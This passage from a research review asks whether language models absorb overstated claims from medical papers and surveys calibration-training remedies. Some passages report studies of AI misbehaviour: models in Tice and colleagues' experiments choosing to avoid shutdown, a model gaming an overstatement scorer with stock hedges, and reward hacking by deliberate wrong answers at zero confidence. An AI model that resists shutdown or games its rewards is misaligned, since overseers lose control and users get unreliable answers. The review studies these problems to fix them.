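Most trials also get far less than a million tokens of text. At 500 tokens a document, a million tokens is 2,000 documents. A famous drug may attract that many, but a trial of 400 patients will not. The threshold may be lower for other material. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted test questions with their answers into the pretraining text of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Repeating a question 4 times raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and repeating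 it 144 times raised it by 19 points. Memorising an answer is easier than adopting a belief, so neither figure measures how often a spun claim must be repeated before a model adopts it.

The closest experiment on hedging, described in *It's All Training* (2026), used SYNTH, a corpus that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. In its question-and-answer material, a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that a model does not learn that every question has a confident answer. The worked reasoning before the answers also contains symbols for certainty and uncertainty. When the researchers retrained a 600-million-parameter model without this reasoning, its recall of facts hardly changed, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points.

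The uncertainty symbols may have helped, but the second model also lost the rest of the reasoning. The hedges in SYNTH mostly concern questions that have no good answer, not findings with weak evidence. No published experiment seems to change how strongly the training text states scientific claims while keeping the findings the same, although the literature on training data is large enough that one could exist.

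### A randomised experiment on spin

Such an experiment has a good precedent in another field. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI, then gave them all the same post-training. The models had to choose between acting as their developers intended and misbehaving, for example by avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on an ordinary corpus chose to misbehave 45 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent for a model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the text. After post-training, and with a prompt that told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

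Training each of those models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. But Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. An experiment on spin could therefore start with an existing base model and train it further to predict the next word in new text, which is called continued pretraining.

The researchers would invent 500 drug trials, most of them with null results, and write a spun and a neutral account of each of the first 400. The two accounts would report the same outcomes and numbers at about the same length, and differ only in the strength of their claims. The researchers would then rewrite each account as many documents, including abstracts, news stories and passages from reviews. The wording needs to vary because a model may learn little from exact copies. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3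 could rarely act on a description after training on 300 identical copies of it, but did so more often after training on paraphrases.

The researchers would assign the trials to groups at random and train four copies of the base model:

| Copy | Trials 1–200 | Trials 201–400 | Trials 401–500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spun | Neutral | Results tables only |
| B | Neutral | Spun | Results tables only |
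| C | Spun | Spun | Results tables only |
| D | Neutral | Neutral | Results tables only |

Copies A and B are trained on equal amounts of spin, but about different trials. If a copy makes stronger claims about the trials that were spun in its training data, the wording of those accounts must be the cause. Copies C and D test whether spin carries over from some trials to others. Both are trained on identical tables for the last 100 trials, so if C makes stronger claims about those trials than D does, it has carried the style over from the other trials.

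All four copies would answer closed-book questions about the trials before and after identical post-training. The base models would get these questions as openings to complete. Coders who do not know which copy wrote an answer would rate the strength of its claims. The researchers should also ask for the trials' numerical results, because they cannot tell whether a model inherited the spin if it never learned about the trial.

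This design makes pass-through easier to measure than it is in a survey of finished models. The warranted strength of a claim is the same in both versions, so it cancels out:

*b* = (*s*ₛ − *s*ₙ) / (*p*ₛ − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*ₛ and *p*ₙ are the average strengths of the spun and neutral texts, and *s*ₛ and *s*ₙ are the average strengths of the model's claims after training on each. This comparison doesn't require deciding exactly what wording the evidence justifies, though that judgment is still needed to say whether the claims are too strong.

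### What each result would mean

The table refers to the gap in strength between a model's claims about spun trials and its claims about neutral ones.

| Base models | After post-training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Models inherit spin, and post-training does not remove it |
| Gap | No gap | Models inherit spin, but post-training removes or hides it |
| No gap | Gap | Base models learn the spun wording but rarely use it until post-training brings it out |
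| No gap | No gap, but all claims are too strong | The new spin had no specific effect, and the overstatement comes from post-training, the earlier corpus or a general habit |
| No gap | No gap, and the claims are accurate | Models do not inherit spin from this amount of text |

If the claims are too strong in every copy, the tests before post-training would show whether the overstatement was already there.

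Testing models only after post-training could be misleading. Tice and colleagues trained one model on extra documents about misbehaving AI. Before post-training, it chose to misbehave more often than the ordinary model (51 against 45 percent), but afterwards it did so less often. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Spin could work the same way, and a researcher who tested only the final models would then conclude that spun text makes models more careful.

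### What could spoil the experiment

The greatest risk of using real trials is that the base model was already trained on the papers. If it learned the published claim about fulvestrant in pretraining, a few neutral accounts may not displace it, and every copy will still generate the claim that the drug is at least as effective as anastrozole. The gap between copies would then be close to zero because the model had inherited the spin before the experiment started. Invented trials avoid this problem but may be less realistic. A second set of real trials, published after the model's training cutoff, would help to show whether the results also hold for real research.

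A model has learned what abstracts usually say about new drugs, and this affects how it describes even an invented one. If it already describes every new drug in the strongest terms, training it on spun documents cannot raise the score any further. The researchers should therefore first test the base model on the results tables and choose trials for which its score can still rise or fall.

The spun and neutral documents could differ in more than the strength of their claims, because a language model asked to write spun accounts may also make them livelier or change which outcomes they report. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text. Their model also mentioned what it had learned too readily, and could bring up Relyvrio when a user asked about a career in health policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data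 reduced this problem.

Timing matters because models partly forget what they have seen. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), the effect of one example in a batch of 256 was measurable 49 training steps later but not at the end of training, although an effect that had stayed the same size would have been detectable. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found signs that text seen late in training has more influence than text seen earlier. Testing the models right after they train on the trial documents would therefore exaggerate the effect of spin. Training them further on ordinary text before testing would give a fairer estimate, as would varying the number of documents per trial from a handful to a few thousand.

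Comparing C with D takes more computing than comparing A with B. Copies A and B provide 400 separate comparisons, one for each trial. A general habit is a property of a whole model, so C and D provide only one comparison however many trials they cover, and the researchers would have to train several pairs to rule out chance. Spin could also spread from one trial to another within A and B and narrow the gap between them. Comparing A's and B's claims about neutral trials with D's claims about the same trials would show whether this had happened.

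Even if spun wording did not affect a small model, it might still affect a much larger one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed their effect at about a billion parameters, and it grew in larger models. Slocum and colleagues also found that false claims took hold at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

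## Attempts to reverse the bias by fine-tuning and other means

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have fine-tuned a language model against scientific spin and then tested its closed-book claims. Yun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "would probably improve performance" on their own tasks, but they did not try it, and all of those tasks give the model the abstract. The results below therefore come from other problems, such as overconfident answers to trivia questions and the prediction of chemical reactions.

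A method that corrects one kind of overstatement may not correct another. A model may have learned the fulvestrant trial's numbers correctly but repeat the usual wording, or it may have learned the published conclusion. It may also overrate new drugs generally because its training text contains few failures. Teaching it to hedge would improve the wording but would not correct the mistaken conclusion or add the missing failures to the training text.

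In some tests, spin had less effect when the prompt warned the model about it. But these prompts include an instruction to check an abstract, and closed-book questions don't provide one.

### Fine-tuning on spun and neutral pairs

Researchers could take pairs of abstracts that describe the same trial, one neutral and one spun, write a question about each trial, and train a model with direct preference optimisation. The preferred answer would follow the neutral abstract, and the rejected answer would follow the spun one. If both answers contain the same facts, the training mostly teaches the model how strongly to state them.

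Few such pairs exist. Boutron's group wrote 30, and Yun and colleagues added 150 written by GPT-4o. Labels for claim strength are more plentiful. Wright used a classifier trained on 4,500 findings labelled for strength and 200 pairs labelled for exaggeration. James and colleagues fine-tuned models to score overstatement in machine learning papers, and fine-tuning made the scores more accurate.

A scorer like this could supply the reward for training another model, though nobody seems to have tried it. The second model might learn to lower its overstatement score without overstating less. James and colleagues' method gave a very low overstatement score to a claim that began "our observations suggest", so a model could get a high reward by opening every claim that way.

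Detectors may also fail on unfamiliar text. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) tests models on a similar task, finding biased wording in clinical notes. GatorTron, a model built for clinical text, reached an F1 score of about 96 out of 100 on notes from the collection used to fine-tune it, but only 60 to 71 on a different collection. Llama 3.3 70B, which was only prompted with examples, scored 85 on the first collection and 68 on the second, so nearly all of the advantage of fine-tuning disappeared on the new notes.

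The pairs contain a shortcut because the neutral version always makes the weaker claim. A model can choose correctly every time by preferring weaker wording, without considering the evidence. All 30 original trials also had null results, so a model trained on them might start to describe drugs that work as "not more effective". To block the shortcut, researchers would have to add cases in which the stronger wording is right, such as trials with clear benefits and the press releases in Wright and Augenstein's data that downplayed the abstract's claim.

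Even with balanced pairs, a model can learn to match its wording to the evidence only if it has some information about how strong the evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh looked for this information inside the 22 open models that had graded medical claims so badly. A linear classifier trained on each model's internal activity predicted the grades with a median AUC of 0.72, which suggests that this activity contains some information about the evidence that is missing from the models' answers.

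The classifier's median accuracy was only 47 percent, while labelling every claim in the test set "low" would have scored 49 percent. The signal it found came largely from the wording of the claims and did not carry over to new medical topics or other grading systems. Teaching these models to state what the classifier found would therefore make them word some kinds of sentence more cautiously, but it probably wouldn't improve their judgment.

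### Matching hedges to a model's own confidence

Another approach, described in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), bases hedges on the model's own uncertainty. The researchers sample many answers to the same question and measure how often the answers agree. They use a fixed table to convert the rate of agreement into a hedging phrase, work the phrase into the answer, and fine-tune the model on the results. They designed the method to change the hedges but not the content of the answers.

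*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, and that improving them takes explicit prompting or fine-tuning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of how well their wording matches the consistency of their answers, where 1 is a perfect match. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its hedges afterwards, but the rewritten hedges can be no better than the confidence estimate they are based on.

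That estimate is the method's weak point in dealing with spin. If nearly every text about fulvestrant calls it "at least as effective", a model will give that answer in nearly every sample. The method will treat this agreement as high confidence and leave the claim unhedged. It would add hedges to claims on which texts disagree, but not to exaggerations that nearly all of them repeat.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

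Post-training includes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards high-scoring answers. Several groups have changed the scoring to penalize unjustified confidence.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models pairs of identical answers, with a high confidence score attached to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high score, even when the answer was a bad one. Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train the reward model further, so that it favoured high confidence on answers that raters had preferred and low confidence on answers that they had rejected. The other was to leave the reward model alone and adjust its score:

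*r* = *r̂* + 2(*r̂* − *r̄*)(*c* − 0.5)

Here *r̂* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, *r̄* is a running average of recent rewards, and *c* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If *r̄* = 0, a good answer with *r̂* = 1 gets a reward of 1.8 when the model states 90 percent confidence and 0.2 when it states 10 percent. A bad answer with *r̂* = −1 gets −1.8 at 90 percent confidence and −0.2 at 10 percent, so stating low confidence reduces the penalty for a bad answer.

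With the retrained reward model, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems fell by 6.44 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Neither remedy requires a list of correct answers, which makes both easier to apply but limits what they can do about spin. If the reward model gives a high score to "fulvestrant is at least as effective", the new training will reward the language model for saying so with confidence.

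Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to put its confidence into ordinary paragraphs. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model merge them into one, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" that reflected how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which read a paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. Apart from technical corrections, the reward was

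reward = log *f*(*y*)

where *f*(*y*) is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer *y*. A reader who gives it 60 percent earns the model −0.51, and a reader misled into giving it 5 percent earns −3.0. A paragraph that sounds sure and is wrong therefore costs far more than one that admits doubt.

Band and colleagues trained models on trivia questions, but calibration also improved on science exam and biomedical questions, with accuracy similar to or better than that of models trained only to be factual. Of the published results, this is the closest to a remedy for overconfident scientific prose. But the training still rewards correct answers whether or not the evidence justifies them.

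Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, addressed models that reason before they answer. Developers usually reward these models with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *c* as well and used

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². A model that is right 70 percent of the time earns 0.49 on average by saying 70 percent and 0.43 by saying 95 percent. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

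The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The last column shows the average result on six other sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
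| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions and halved it on unfamiliar ones. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high and that the model could still be confident in several contradictory answers. Prompting helped much less. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

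A model rewarded only for calibration can score perfectly by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness does not always prevent this. If the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, a model that has a 50 percent chance of being right and reports that confidence averages about −0.19, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this can happen on practical datasets and gives conditions that rule it out.

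A further limit is that a model can learn only from the confidence levels it already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that always gives its confidence as 90 or 100 percent is never rewarded for giving 40. Similarly, a model that never describes the fulvestrant trial as inconclusive could not learn to do so from rewards alone, and would first need examples of such answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

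When training a model on scientific claims, the source of the correct answers matters more than the reward formula. If researchers take those answers from the conclusions of abstracts, the training will make the model more confident in the spin. Registered trial outcomes would be a better source. Researchers could train a model to forecast whether each trial met its primary outcome and reward accurate probabilities, much as Igoe and colleagues did with biology experiments. That could correct a model's general expectation that drugs succeed. It might not change the model's prose, because a model can give a probability of 55 percent when asked for a number and still write "at least as effective" when asked to explain the trial.

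### Adding failed results to the training data

Lee argues that adding failed studies to the training text would correct the bias at its source, and Chauhan proposes training on databases of null results. Lee's main evidence is *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025), which used a specialised model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction.

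Toniato and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to distinguish successful reactions from 748 failed ones. The table shows how often each model predicted the right product.

| Successful reactions available | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

In the first dataset, learning from failures helped when successes were scarce, but ordinary fine-tuning did better when successes were plentiful. The failures in this dataset were artificial, and researchers can generate them by moving one atom of the correct product to the wrong place. In a second dataset, from real laboratory screening, learning from failures gave a small advantage in both cases.

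Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that had succeeded, so their results do not measure overstatement. A model that expected every reaction to work would not have scored lower for it. The medical literature also has plenty of reported successes, which makes it similar to the case in which failures did not help. Chemists, like other scientists, have too few reported failures to work with. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* notes that chemists do not publish failed reactions, and recommends electronic laboratory notebooks as a way to collect them.

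The way failures are described in the corpus would matter too. In the surveys, more than half of the abstracts of null trials contain spin, so adding more of them would add spin along with the missing failures. Registry entries with plain results avoid this, but they are short. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to make a model accept one false claim, so a single registry entry would probably not displace a trial's published conclusion. Thousands of entries for different failed trials might still change a model's general expectations. Some failures are also uninformative, since a null result from a small trial may mean only that the trial was too small.

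### Labelling documents by source

A model trained on documents labeled as registry entries or press releases might learn to write like either one on request. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 percent of pretraining, they put the source site's web address before each document. They left the addresses out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them.

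A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens in this way, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Adding an address to a prompt also changed the model's output. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, the model got 60.9 percent right, compared with 53.6 percent after the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. Training with scrambled addresses also worked, so the labels seem to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

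Gao and colleagues did not measure the strength of claims. Their closest test was TruthfulQA, where the labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But the ordinary model trained on more text reached 37.8, and they ran each experiment only once.

Labeling training documents by website could separate journals from news sites and trial registries, and a researcher could then put a registry's web address before a question about fulvestrant. It would do little to separate spun abstracts from careful ones, because the same journal publishes both. Finer labels would require running a spin detector over the corpus first, and the model would then be trained on the detector's errors.

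Training with labels may also work less well for closed-book questions, because they are usually short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the method on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring a text's hidden structure from a short prompt, and about equal with a longer one.

### The cost of over-correction

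A model that says smoking "may" cause lung cancer is also wrong about the evidence. Any method that rewards caution can produce this error, and the usual measures can miss it. Band and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every claim the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time could say "60 percent" about everything, which wouldn't help readers tell which claims are more likely to be true. They checked for this and found that their model used a wide range of confidence levels. But their trained models also made vaguer claims when writing biographies, which raised their measured accuracy.

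To detect over-correction, researchers need a test set that mixes strong and weak evidence and includes weak findings that the literature reports fairly. The invented example below uses a scale on which 4 is "reduces", 3 is "probably reduces", 2 is "may reduce" and 1 is "it is unclear whether it reduces". The model's scores are averages over many answers.

| Claim | Warranted | Published | Model before training | After uniform hedging | After targeted correction |
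|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Average overstatement** | | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pass-through** | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Before training, the model states A and B correctly and overstates C and D by one level. Uniform hedging lowers every score by half a level, so the model now understates A and B by half a level and still overstates C and D by half a level. The average overstatement drops to zero, but the gap between the fairly reported claims and the spun ones is still one level. Pass-through therefore stays at 0.5, and only the targeted correction removes it.

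Researchers who tested only on C and D would see uniform hedging halve overstatement, but they would miss the harm to A and B. They would have the same problem if they tested only on the paired abstracts from null trials.

No study of calibration training seems to have measured how often it makes a model hedge settled scientific findings. Existing collections of claims could be used to measure this, but they need some sorting first. Tayebi Arasteh's collection has 513 claims in the highest grade, but only 117 of them are both well supported and still considered true. Nearly all the others endorse practices that later trials overturned.

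### What each method could fix

The table applies the results above to scientific claims. Its entries are predictions, since nobody has tested any of these methods on inherited spin.

| Method | Wording | Belief about a study | Missing null results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spun and neutral pairs | Yes, with a risk of weakening every claim | Probably not, unless many documents repeat the neutral account | No |
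| Hedges based on the model's own confidence | Only where its answers vary | No | No |
| Corrected reward models | Partly, by removing the reward for sounding sure | No | No |
| Calibration rewards with known answers | Stated probabilities more than prose | Yes, if the answers do not come from spun text | Partly, if they include registered failures |
| Failed results in the training text | Not directly | For the added studies, given enough text | Yes |
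| Source labels | Possibly, by calling up a careful style | Unclear | No |

Researchers could combine the methods, using registered outcomes to correct a model's predictions and then balanced pairs to teach it to word its claims accordingly. They would have to test the model on trials left out of the training, because a model can learn the approved sentence about fulvestrant and still exaggerate the results of other trials.

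No training method can restore results that nobody recorded. Trial registries include many failed drug trials, so a model could at least learn from them how often drugs fail. But Franco and colleagues found that researchers had never written up some experiments, and for these there is no text to add to the training data and no outcome to reward.
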